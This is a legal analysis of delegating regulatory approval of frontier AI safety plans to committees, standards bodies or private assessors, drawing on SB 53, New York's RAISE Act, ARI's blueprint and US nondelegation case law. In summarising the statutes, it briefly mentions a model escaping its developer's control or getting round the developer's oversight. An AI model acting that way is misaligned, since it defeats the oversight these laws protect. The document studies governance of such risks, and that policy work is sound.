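# Delegating Approval of Frontier AI Safety Plans to Committees, Standards Bodies and Private Assessors

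## Safety plans and the kinds of approval a regulator can share

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer's safety plan describes how the company identifies, measures and reduces catastrophic risks from those models. The large developers first wrote these plans voluntarily, but California and New York now require them, and both states' statutes call them frontier AI frameworks. Some proposals would also have a government regulator approve each plan.

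A regulator with the power to approve safety plans may not want to exercise all of it alone. It could ask an expert committee, a standards body or a private assessor to do part of the work, and could even let that delegate give an approval that counts before any official has decided. Whether the law allows this depends heavily on what the regulator delegates. People use "approval" for anything from a favourable opinion to permission to put a model on the market, so the terms need defining first.

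### What a plan contains and what a regulator would judge

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, is a good place to see what goes into a plan. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the full text, lists ten subjects that a plan must address. At the core is a conditional promise. The developer defines thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, explains how it tests whether a model has reached one, and describes the mitigations it will then apply. The other subjects are:

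- the use of national and international standards;
- the review of mitigations before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- the use of outside parties to assess risks;
- the updating of the plan;
- the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model);
- the response to safety incidents;
- internal governance;
- the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the developer's own oversight.

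The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from one of three things: expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Companies must have a plan if they train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

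In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a somewhat different list in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for a US federal law. A plan would have to address five domains of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, offensive cyber capability, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. For each domain, the developer would have to state how it evaluates the risk, why that method is good enough, which test results or behaviours require it to respond, and when it will notify the federal government.

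Checking that such a document is complete is a nearly clerical task for an official. It is harder to judge what ARI calls adequacy and compliance. A plan is adequate if following it to the letter would meet the minimum standard of safety, and a developer is compliant if it does follow the plan. ARI's fictional account of a company called Unicorn AI illustrates the difference. Unicorn tests a new model for hacking ability, as its plan provides, and finds it just below the threshold. Government evaluators with better tools then draw out more of the same model's ability and find that it exceeds the threshold. A check on compliance alone could have passed Unicorn's original test, because the company had done what it promised, but its testing method was too weak. The regulator in the story later adds a minimum method for cyber tests to the federal standards.

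### Publishing a plan and having it approved

Under SB 53, a large developer must write a safety plan, follow it and publish it on its website. It must review the plan every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within thirty days. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer that publishes no compliant plan or breaks its own plan, for up to $1 million per violation. No official has to read the plan before it takes effect, and the developer may deploy a model once it has published the plan and a short report on that model.

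The Attorney General could arguably use the words "compliant document" to challenge a plan with little substance in court, and the challenge would presumably succeed if the plan skipped one of the ten subjects. A plan that addressed all ten badly would be harder to challenge, because the duty is to describe how the developer approaches each subject, and an honest description of a lax approach seems to satisfy it.

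New York took the same approach. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its ten subjects match California's almost word for word, but New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

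Under the New York statute, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services and paid its share of the office's costs. This precondition could be mistaken for a licence, but the items the legislature listed for the statement are names, addresses, owners and contact persons. The office may also make rules requiring developers to send it their safety plans, but the Act gives it no express power to reject them.

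ARI complained about this gap in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a statement of minimum conditions published shortly before the blueprint. It wrote that no existing law or proposal requires developers to have safety practices that adequately address the risks. ARI was making the case for its own proposal, but the two state statutes support its claim.

A developer that needs approval for its safety plan must wait if the government does not respond, unless the legislature has provided otherwise, whereas a developer that only has to publish its plan may proceed. The developer must also persuade the regulator in advance, so the state no longer has to prove a violation afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and the regulator uses the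 results to decide whether it may take that step. They argue that the combination of testing and veto changes behaviour well before any decision. A regulator usually sets a stricter standard for release than the firm would, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would, and a firm that plans to release more products has reason to maintain a good relationship with the regulator.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the drug approval model transfers easily to frontier AI. Drug regulators deal with an identifiable molecule and a fairly well-known set of risks. With frontier AI, it is hard to say what the regulated product is, and the harms are so uncertain that nobody can assign them reliable probabilities. Approving a plan partly avoids the problem of defining the product, because a plan is a document with a named company behind it. It does little about the uncertainty over harms, because a regulator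 cannot tell whether a threshold is in the right place without tests it trusts.

Several federal proposals fall between the two duties. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would require the largest developers to take part in a government testing programme before they deploy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This is a lighter condition than having to pass the tests. The AI company Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that is closer to a duty to publish. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would publish safety plans and outside evaluators would review them regularly, but only the Department of Commerce could seek to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge.

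### Approval by the regulator itself

ARI's blueprint is the clearest detailed American example of the opposite choice. It would cover only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator sets minimum standards for plans and revises them in cycles, drawing on developers' published commitments, government technical analysis and outside research. The level of safety may rise but not fall from one cycle to the next. Each developer files a plan, which the regulator judges against the standards in force. In ARI's Unicorn story, the company files its plan within 60 days of coming under the law, and the plan enters a public catalogue only after the regulator has "reviewed and approved" it.

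Even after its plan is approved, Unicorn must give 45 days' notice before it deploys any new model, including inside the company. A government team then has 30 days to test the model with its safeguards removed, and can get more time only for cause and on written request. If the team finds nothing in that period, Unicorn may go ahead. ARI defends the deadline by arguing that "a gate without a timetable is an indefinite hold". The story gives no timetable for approving the plan, though the same objection seems to apply there.

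When the government's testers find something, the lead examiner sends a letter and Unicorn has seven days to answer. Deployment stops in the meantime because Unicorn's own plan requires it at that threshold. For unforeseen dangers, ARI would let named senior officials order a developer to halt its activity immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

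ARI would eventually allow private assessors to check compliance, which it regards as a technical finding against a fixed and published text. Adequacy is a judgement that shapes future rules, and in the blueprint it is "never delegated". Compliance checks would be delegated in three phases. At first, the government does every examination itself. Later, in each domain of risk, an accredited private assessor chosen by the developer examines the developer alongside the government. In the last phase, two private assessors, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, do most of the examinations. The government still does some itself, and only it can impose binding consequences in any phase.

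The line between checking compliance and judging adequacy is less clear than ARI suggests. Suppose Unicorn's plan promised "rigorous" cyber tests. To check whether the company kept that promise, an assessor would have to decide how rigorous a test must be, which is most of what judging adequacy means. The more loosely a developer drafts its plan, the more of the regulator's judgement passes to whoever checks compliance. Still, the blueprint gives a useful baseline in which a public body decides whether to approve a plan and everyone else supplies evidence for that decision.

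### Audit, assessment, certification, licence and approval

These five words overlap in ordinary use, and drafters apply them inconsistently. Their legal effects distinguish them better than their dictionary meanings do.

An **audit** is an independent examination of a developer's conduct or records against a stated standard, often the developer's own plan. The resulting report may embarrass the developer or start an investigation, but it does not itself permit or forbid anything. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits of this kind from 2030. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law omits this requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's legislators also dropped an audit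 requirement.

An **assessment** is a broader expert judgement about, for example, how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work. In California and New York, a developer must describe how it uses third parties for assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but the assessor's opinion is not binding.

A **certification** is a declaration by a body with recognised standing that something meets a standard. Its legal effect depends entirely on the legislature, which might attach access to a market, a presumption that the holder has obeyed the law, or protection from lawsuits. Without any such effect, a certificate is only a formal assessment. ARI would attach none of these protections, so a developer with a clean examination could still face a claim under state law.

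A **licence** is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. It usually attaches to a person or business, runs for a set period and comes with conditions. A similar arrangement can arise without a statute. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and ARI called the result a de facto licensing scheme.

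In this report, **approval** means a decision that a particular safety plan meets the legal test, so the developer may take a step it could not lawfully take before. An audit can become an approval even if it is still called an audit. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 outline calls for independent audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release covered models. If a failed audit barred the release, the auditor would hold the power to approve.

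Three further terms describe how an approval comes about when a delegate has a part in it:

- **Interim approval** is a provisional approval with legal effect from the day the delegate gives it until the regulator confirms it, revokes it or lets it expire.
- **Ratification** is the regulator's own decision to adopt what a delegate has recommended or provisionally approved.
- **Deemed approval** arises because the regulator has not objected by a deadline. "Deemed" signals a legal fiction, in which the law treats something as done although nobody did it.

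Under SB 53, a developer that meets a federal incident-reporting rule is "deemed in compliance" with California's rule, but only if a state office has designated the federal rule beforehand. This differs from deemed approval of a safety plan, which requires no official act.

### Why a regulator might want help, and from whom

The usual reasons for delegating approval are speed and scarce expertise, though sources weigh them differently. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information about frontier AI. They recommend that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply broad safety principles, while governments urgently build up their own capacity. They also assume that a regulator is better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed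 rules. On that view, a regulator with few staff should delegate other tasks before it delegates judgments of adequacy.

ARI thinks the government can and must keep deep expertise of its own, but expects it to run short of staff. More developers, more domains of risk and more points at which a model needs examination would create more work than public staff could handle. A shortage of staff and a shortage of expertise call for different kinds of delegation. If the regulator lacks staff, it can delegate routine checks and keep the decision. If it has nobody able to judge a threshold for biological risk, it needs help with the decision itself, and a later signature from an official who could not have judged the plan adds little. ARI also notes that no healthy market of private assessors exists yet, so a regulator that delegated early might find that its delegates lacked the same experts.

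A delegate can take one of three forms. An **expert committee** is a group of individuals, such as scientists and former officials, brought together by the government or under a statute to judge plans. A **standards body** is an organisation that writes technical or procedural standards, usually by agreement among experts and industry, and it could judge plans against its own standard. A **private assessor** is a non-governmental organisation that examines a particular developer's plan or its compliance, often for a fee. American drafters have recently begun calling a private assessor with a government licence or designation an independent verification organisation (IVO). Private assessors appear in California's SB 813 and in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER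 Act was still being rewritten in late November 2026.

### One plan, four versions

In a hypothetical case, a statute forbids a developer to deploy a new frontier model, meaning to offer it to outside users, until its safety plan is approved. The developer has a finished model and files its plan on day 0. A delegate judges the plan by day 30, and the regulator has until day 120 to decide. If the delegate refuses, the developer may take the plan to the regulator, which can still approve it by that deadline. The four versions of this case differ only in the force of the delegate's judgement.

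| Version | Who decides | Day 31 | Refusal | Regulator silent on day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Advice** | The regulator | The developer waits | The delegate's refusal binds nobody; the regulator's refusal blocks deployment | No approval; the developer keeps waiting |
| **B. Ratification** | The delegate approves, but only the regulator's adoption gives the approval force | The developer waits | The delegate's refusal stands unless the regulator overrides it; the regulator's refusal blocks deployment | No approval; the developer keeps waiting |
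| **C. Interim approval** | The delegate for the time being, the regulator for good | The developer may deploy | The delegate's refusal prevents early deployment; the regulator's refusal revokes the interim approval | The interim approval expires and the developer must withdraw the model |
| **D. Deemed approval** | The delegate, unless the regulator objects in time | The developer waits | The delegate's refusal stands unless the regulator overrides it; the regulator's objection blocks deployment | The delegate's approval becomes final and the developer may deploy |

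In version A, the delegate's report is one piece of evidence among others. The regulator can approve a plan the delegate disliked or reject one it praised, but must give its own reasons either way. The developer gains little time, although the regulator has a prepared file to work from starting on day 30. If day 120 passes without an answer, the developer can press for a decision, perhaps in court, but still cannot deploy without approval.

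Version B looks almost the same to the developer, who waits just as long, but the regulator now decides whether to adopt the delegate's approval rather than simply whether the plan is adequate. An official could make that decision after weeks of study or in an afternoon. The right to take a refusal to the regulator matters here too. Without it, a delegate that could not approve a plan by itself could still block one, because its refusal would leave the regulator nothing to ratify.

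Version C is the only one in which the developer can deploy with only the delegate's approval. It may do so for the 89 days from day 31 to day 120, unless the regulator revokes the approval sooner. Revocation ends the permission but cannot undo what happened under it. If the developer has published the model's weights, people who downloaded them will still have copies. If it has kept the model on its own servers, it can switch the model off, but customers may depend on it by then. A regulator that would have hesitated to allow the model on day 31 may find it even harder to order a withdrawal on day 120. The regulator's silence hurts the developer in this version, so the developer has a strong reason to want a prompt decision.

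Under version D, the regulator formally keeps all its power, and the developer waits as long as in versions A and B. But a delegate's approval becomes final if the regulator does nothing. If the regulator has enough staff to examine only two plans in 120 days and five arrive with a delegate's approval, three become final without any official having studied them. The 30-day test window in ARI's story also lets a developer proceed when the government raises no concern, but in that case the regulator has already approved the plan and public employees have spent the month testing the model.

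Early effect and approval by silence are separate choices, and a legislature could combine them. The developer would deploy on day 31 under an interim approval, which would become final on day 120 if the regulator said nothing. A plan could then go from filing to permanent approval without a decision by any public official. That combination would be the hardest to defend under American constitutional law, which allows a private body to help govern only if it stays subordinate to a public authority.

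## Whether an agency may hand over approval when its statute is silent

An American regulator has only the powers the legislature gave it. So before a court asks whether the Constitution lets a private body approve safety plans, it asks whether Congress let the regulator pass that power on. Lawyers call the transfer subdelegation, because Congress has already delegated the power once, to the agency. If a frontier AI law provided only that "the regulator shall approve" each plan, the regulator's lawyers would have to work out what delegation the law allows.

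### The telephone switch case

The leading case is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress tried to open local telephone service to competition by making the established companies share parts of their networks with newcomers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to choose which parts, and to consider whether lack of access would "impair" a newcomer's service. Courts rejected its first two attempts, the second partly because it imposed broad national duties on markets that differed from one another. The FCC responded in 2003 with a provisional national finding that newcomers needed access to the switches serving homes and small businesses, and it let state utility commissions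 depart from that finding in particular markets.

The states had wide discretion. The FCC told them to lift the access duty wherever a market had at least three competitors besides the established company, or two other firms offering their switches wholesale, but it let them define the market almost as they liked, and so largely decide how many competitors it contained. If a state did not finish within nine months, the FCC would do the analysis itself. A company that disliked a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC did not promise to answer by any date, or at all.

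The FCC argued that an agency may subdelegate unless Congress has forbidden it. Judge Stephen Williams, writing for the court, accepted this only for an agency's own staff. Courts presume that an official may pass a decision to a subordinate unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise, but passing it to an outside body, "private or sovereign", requires affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. The court rejected the FCC's delegation to state commissions even though they were public bodies with their own authority over telephone companies, so a court is unlikely to treat delegation to a private assessor more favorably.

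Williams gave two reasons. When an outsider decides, the public cannot easily tell whom to hold responsible, and the outsider may pursue different goals from the agency's. Stephenson (2021), who was Williams's law clerk that term, adds in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* that the FCC may have been tempted to let the states take over a fight in which both sides were lobbying hard. An AI regulator could be tempted in the same way. The worry about differing goals is weaker for one national expert committee than for fifty state commissions, but it is at least as strong for an assessor paid by developers.

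The court struck down the FCC's national finding along with the states' role in making local exceptions, because the FCC had conceded that the finding would be too broad without those exceptions. A regulator that builds its whole approval system around an unlawful delegation similarly risks losing the whole system.

### Outside help that the court allowed

The FCC had cited several cases in which agencies relied on outsiders. Williams answered that the agencies in those cases had still made the decisions themselves, and he sorted the permissible help into conditions, facts and advice.

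An agency may require an outsider's consent before granting permission if it has broad discretion to permit or forbid the activity and the outsider's decision is reasonably connected to its own. The official in charge of the Fire Island seashore, for example, issued driving permits only to people who already held one from the neighbouring town. The FCC, by contrast, had handed over "almost the entire determination" of whether a specific statutory test was met. An AI regulator with broad discretion could perhaps require a security certificate from an outside laboratory as one condition among several, but it could not make an assessor's verdict on the whole plan the only condition.

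An agency may also have a contractor collect facts. One federal agency hired a private firm to survey residential treatment centres but decided for itself which centres to certify. Stephenson notes that such facts can settle a case in practice, provided the outsider does not exercise the agency's discretion. A private assessor could therefore run a cyber test on a model and report the score, but the regulator would have to judge whether the developer has set its threshold in the right place.

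Finally, an agency may take advice, including policy recommendations, if it makes the final decision itself. It may not "rubber-stamp" the advice, and a vague claim of final authority does not make it lawful to hand the decision to someone else.

An earlier D.C. Circuit case, *Tabor* (1977), falls somewhere between conditions and facts. A federal board that certified actuaries for pension plans let applicants pass either its own examination or that of a recognised private society. The court upheld this because the board supervised the process throughout and the private examination was only a short cut to meeting one of the board's requirements. *Tabor* is probably the most useful precedent for a regulator that wants to accept a standards body's certificate for part of a plan.

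### What counts as keeping the final decision

Most agencies that rely on outsiders will claim to keep final authority. In *National Park and Conservation Ass'n v. Stanton*, Kessler (1999), a federal trial judge in Washington, tested such a claim in detail. Congress had put the Secretary of the Interior in charge of the Niobrara, a scenic river in Nebraska that runs largely through private land. The department's National Park Service handed management of the river to a local council, on which it kept one vote. The council's fifteen members were mostly county commissioners, landowners and representatives of local interests. A year and a half later, it had not hired any employees.

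The Park Service argued that it could review the council's work at all times and could end the agreement on sixty days' notice. Kessler held that these powers were not "final reviewing authority". The Service could not veto a decision, review one before it took effect, appoint or remove the other members, or control the council's money. She thought the Service was unlikely to use its one real power, termination, because it had argued that it could not manage the river effectively without local support. An AI regulator with too few staff to review plans would depend on its only competent assessor in much the same way.

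In *Fund for Animals v. Kempthorne* (Sack, 2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, adopted the D.C. Circuit's rule but found that the agency had not delegated its authority. The Fish and Wildlife Service had let state agencies, tribes and federal agriculture officials in about half the states kill cormorants, a protected fish-eating bird, without individual permits. The Service's order allowed this only to protect fish, wildlife and plants, and it fixed the species, places and methods. Anyone who planned to kill more than a tenth of a breeding colony had to give thirty days' notice, and the Service could forbid the killing. The Service also received annual reports and could suspend or revoke anyone's authority.

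The cormorant case helps an AI regulator less than it first seems to. The bird statute required only "suitable regulations permitting and governing" the killing and, as Sack pointed out, did not require prior permission for each instance, so the Service did what Congress asked by writing the rule. If a statute requires the regulator to approve each plan, a general rule cannot replace those individual decisions. If Congress instead told a regulator to make rules about which models companies may deploy, *Kempthorne* would be a much closer precedent.

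### After *Loper Bright*

The FCC also argued in 2004 that the court should defer to its view that statutory silence allowed subdelegation. It relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of a silent or ambiguous statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* describes the doctrine as a foundation of administrative law for four decades. The D.C. Circuit refused to defer, because Congress does not create an ambiguity merely by failing to forbid something.

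In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute best means. The decision has a limited effect on subdelegation. Agencies can no longer argue that courts should defer to their view that a silent statute permits it. The D.C. Circuit had already rejected that argument, though an agency might have tried it in other circuits. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) lists as an open question which *Chevron*-era precedents still bind courts. The overruling doesn't undermine the 2004 ruling, however, because Williams reached his conclusion about subdelegation without deferring to the agency.

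A loosely worded grant of authority might still let a regulator delegate approval. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, point out that the Supreme Court recognised that some statutes give agencies discretion, and that courts review the use of that discretion only for reasoned decision-making. If the AI statute let the regulator approve plans "under procedures the regulator prescribes", the regulator could claim that using an outside approver is one such procedure.

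Scholars disagree about how clear a grant of discretion must be. *Chevron's Legacy* (2025) argues that a statute can give an agency interpretive authority without saying so in the plainest terms. *Can There Still Be "Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright"?*, from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, argues that the grant needs an express basis in the text. It opposes Stephenson, who would treat some imprecise wording as an implicit grant. But even Stephenson's view concerns what Congress gave the agency, not whether the agency may pass it on. Power over how to review a plan does not obviously include power to choose who approves it, and the D.C. Circuit held that a general grant ordinarily lets an agency delegate only to its federal subordinates.

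A regulator that relied on its statute's silence to create a private gatekeeper for frontier models might also run into the major questions doctrine. The National Academies summarise the doctrine as requiring Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions that are unheralded, transformative or of major political or economic consequence.

### How Congress gives permission

Two federal safety statutes contain the kind of permission the FCC lacked. The broader clause is 49 U.S.C. 44702(d) (*Issuance of certificates*), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on when it uses private designees. It lets the FAA Administrator delegate to a qualified private person matters related to the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, and to "issuing the certificate". Without that last phrase, the clause would cover only the fact gathering that courts allow even without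 express permission.

The surrounding provisions keep the FAA in control. The delegation is subject to any regulations, supervision and review the Administrator prescribes, and the Administrator may withdraw it at any time for any reason. Anyone affected by a private person's action may ask the Administrator to reconsider it, and the Administrator may also do so without a request. If the Administrator finds the action "unreasonable or unwarranted", the Administrator must change or reverse it. Since 2020 the FAA has also had to check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature of a large aircraft before delegating safety findings on that feature. Routine matters are exempt from this requirement.

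An older version of the clause allowed the FAA to reconsider a private person's action "either before or after it has become effective". The editors who recodified it shortened this to "at any time" to save words. Congress evidently understood that a private decision could take effect before any official reviewed it. The aviation clause goes further than an interim approval in one respect, because it sets no date on which the private decision lapses unless the agency confirms it.

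The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much narrower permission for medical devices under 21 U.S.C. 360m. Accredited outside reviewers examine the reports that manufacturers file before selling certain devices and recommend how the FDA should classify each device. The reviewer must give written reasons. The FDA must decide within thirty days, but the section does not make approval automatic if it misses that deadline. If the FDA departs from the recommendation, it must explain why in detail.

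Congress barred outside reviewers from assessing the highest-risk class of devices. They may review permanent implants and life-sustaining devices only if the FDA specifically allows it. A reviewer may have no ownership or financial tie to a device maker, although the manufacturer pays the reviewer and picks it from at least two that the FDA offers. Accreditation lasts three years, with site visits in between, and the FDA's power to use outside reviewers expires on 1 October 2027 unless Congress renews it. The FDA could probably have taken advice without a statute, but it would have needed one to bind itself to the deadline.

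### Versions A to D under a silent statute

Suppose the AI statute forbids deployment until a plan is approved and adds only that "the regulator shall approve" plans that meet its standard. Version A, in which the delegate advises, would be lawful as long as the regulator studied the advice and was free to depart from it. Records showing that the regulator sometimes departed from the advice would help in court.

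In version B, the delegate approves the plan and the regulator ratifies that approval. A court would probably treat the delegate's "approval" as advice, whatever the regulator called it, and uphold the arrangement if the regulator itself decided whether the plan was adequate. The regulator would invite the rubber-stamp objection if it signed without studying the plan, or if it seldom heard developers whose plans the delegate had refused.

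Version C, interim approval, would very likely be unlawful. From day 31 the developer could deploy because an outside body had found the statutory test satisfied, which is the transfer Williams condemned. The regulator could reply that it may revoke the approval at any time and must decide by day 120, so its oversight is prompter and more certain than the FCC's was. That argument is respectable, but it must overcome the statute's wording, which bars deployment before *the regulator* approves. The regulator also might be unable to issue an interim approval even through its own staff, because a power to approve does not clearly include a power to approve provisionally. If it does have that power, giving the task to its staff is safest, because the first presumption protects them.

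Version D fails for a similar reason. If the approval becomes final because the regulator stays silent, no official has approved anything. The thirty-day veto in *Kempthorne* worked in much the same way, but the statute there did not require individual approval.

### What the drafter must add

A legislature that wants version C or D has to write it into the statute. The aviation and device clauses, and the mistakes in the other cases, suggest what the text should contain:

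- **The act itself.** The regulator "may delegate the giving of an interim approval" to a named body or a defined class of assessors. A power to "consult" or "use" them would leave the doubt in place. A statute that gives assessors some other task, such as audits, and omits approval may even count against the regulator. The D.C. Circuit found it reassuring that Congress had given the states express roles elsewhere in the 1996 Act.
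- **The legal effect.** The statute should create interim approval as a category of its own, with a starting date, a maximum length and a rule about what the developer must do with a deployed model when the approval ends.
- **The effect of silence.** If the regulator misses its deadline, the approval must either lapse or become final, and only the legislature can safely choose the second.
- **Control over single decisions.** The regulator needs power to reopen, suspend or reverse any approval, on request or unprompted. Power to dismiss the delegate is not enough, as *Stanton* shows. For a final decision on a safety plan, the regulator should also look at the plan afresh. The aviation test of "unreasonable or unwarranted" starts from the private person's decision and asks what is wrong with it.
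- **Limits on what it may delegate.** Following the device law, Congress could exclude the most dangerous categories, such as plans for models with serious biological capabilities.
- **Conditions for the delegate.** These include accreditation, independence from developers, who chooses and pays the assessor, and perhaps an expiry date for the whole power.
- **A fallback.** The statute should state what happens to existing approvals, and who decides pending applications, if a court strikes down the delegation.

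## The constitutional limit on giving government power to private bodies

Even if Congress expressly allowed a private assessor to give an interim approval, an opponent could still argue that the Constitution forbids it, mainly under the private nondelegation doctrine. The Supreme Court developed that doctrine in three cases between 1936 and 1940 and returned to it in 2025. Two federal appeals courts have since applied the 2025 decision to the same horse-racing statute and reached opposite results.

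### Public and private delegation

American lawyers use "nondelegation" for two rules. The first, the public nondelegation doctrine, limits what Congress may leave to another branch of government. Only Congress can make federal law, but it may let an agency fill in the details if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. To do that, Congress must make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. So far the test has been easy to pass. The Supreme Court has accepted even an instruction to set "fair and equitable" prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026).

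The private nondelegation doctrine limits who may receive government power. A private body may wield it only if the body functions "subordinately" to a federal agency that has "authority and surveillance" over its activities. This supervision is required even if Congress gives the private body precise instructions.

A law that limits private bodies to an advisory role can still be unconstitutional. The law in *Schechter Poultry* (1935) let the President adopt codes of fair competition that trade groups proposed. In the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025), one of the two horse-racing decisions, Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton explains that the trade groups were only advisers because the President had complete discretion over their proposals. The Supreme Court still refused to enforce the law because Congress had given the President too little guidance. It rejected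 the government's argument that the industry's involvement made up for this.

The private nondelegation doctrine rests on two objections. The first is based on the separation of powers. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the President. Sutton reasons that if the branches may not trade these powers among themselves, they may not hand them to an outsider whom nobody can elect, remove or impeach. The second is based on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. A firm regulated by its rivals has reason to fear that they will use that power in their own interest.

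The two objections also have different remedies. Giving an agency full control over the private body answers the separation-of-powers objection, even if the body's members have a stake in the outcome. Strict conflict-of-interest rules answer much of the due process objection, but the separation-of-powers objection remains because a private body is still in charge.

Both objections rest on the premise that the delegate is private, and the statute's label does not settle whether it is. The Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government because Congress had created it by statute for governmental purposes and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. If a court classifies a delegate as governmental, it then asks whether Congress gave the delegate an intelligible principle and whether the delegate's members were appointed as the Constitution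 requires.

### Coal and tobacco, 1936 to 1940

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court considered a statute that let part of the coal industry set wages and hours for all of it. If producers of more than two-thirds of the tonnage agreed on maximum hours with representatives of more than half the miners, those limits also bound smaller producers who had not agreed. The statute had a similar procedure for minimum wages in each district.

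The Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". It reasoned that an official is presumably disinterested, while large coal producers may well have interests opposed to those of the competitors they regulate. The holding rested on the smaller producers' right to due process, although courts now also cite it as a separation-of-powers precedent.

Three years later, in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court upheld the Tobacco Inspection Act, which gave tobacco growers a vote on where it applied. The Act let the Secretary of Agriculture designate auction markets where nobody could sell tobacco until a federal inspector had graded it, but only if two-thirds of the growers voting in a referendum approved. Warehousemen and auctioneers who opposed inspection argued that Congress had let the growers legislate. The Court answered that Congress had written the rule and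 made only its application to each market depend on the growers' consent, whereas in *Carter Coal* a private majority had written the terms and forced them on a minority.

That distinction is narrower than it seems, since growers who lost the vote also had to accept inspection. But no grower controlled the content of the rule. *Currin* therefore supports a law that makes private consent a condition for applying a public rule. It gives less support to a law under which a private body must decide what the rule requires in a particular case.

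Congress rewrote the coal law after *Carter Coal*, and the Court reviewed the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Under the new law, regional boards of producers proposed minimum prices and other rules to a federal commission, which could "approve, disapprove, or modify" them. The Court upheld the arrangement because the boards worked under the commission's authority and surveillance, so Congress had not entrusted lawmaking to the industry. The producers on the boards had as much of a stake in the outcome as those in *Carter Coal*, but they no longer had the power to decide.

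### *FCC v. Consumers' Research*

The 2025 case concerned the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet service, largely for rural areas and people on low incomes. A statute requires telecommunications carriers to contribute to the fund. The FCC, the agency in the telephone switch case, has long relied on a private nonprofit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative Company, to run it. The company estimates the fund's expenses and submits projections of the carriers' revenue. The FCC uses these figures to set the "contribution factor", essentially expenses divided by revenue, which determines how much each carrier pays.

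Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, and other challengers argued that Congress had given the FCC too little guidance on how much to raise, and that the FCC had then unlawfully handed the job to a private company. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan. It also rejected the lower court's theory that two delegations, each perhaps lawful alone, could violate the Constitution in combination, reasoning that the doctrines limiting delegation to agencies and to private bodies "do not operate on the same axis".

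On the private delegation, Kagan found the company "broadly subordinate" to the FCC. Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, the other horse-racing decision, picks out the facts that mattered:

- The FCC appointed the company's board and approved its budget.
- The company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic".
- It had to carry out all its tasks in line with the FCC's directions.
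- The FCC could review its actions *de novo*, meaning afresh and without deferring to it.

The FCC could also check and revise each projection, which had no legal or practical effect until the FCC decided that it should.

The challengers replied that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. Kagan thought this made no difference. In such schemes, she wrote, it is enough that private recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". On that view, a court need not ask how hard the officials thought before they agreed. Under the FCC's rules, the projections and the contribution factor even count as approved if the agency takes no action within fourteen days of announcing them.

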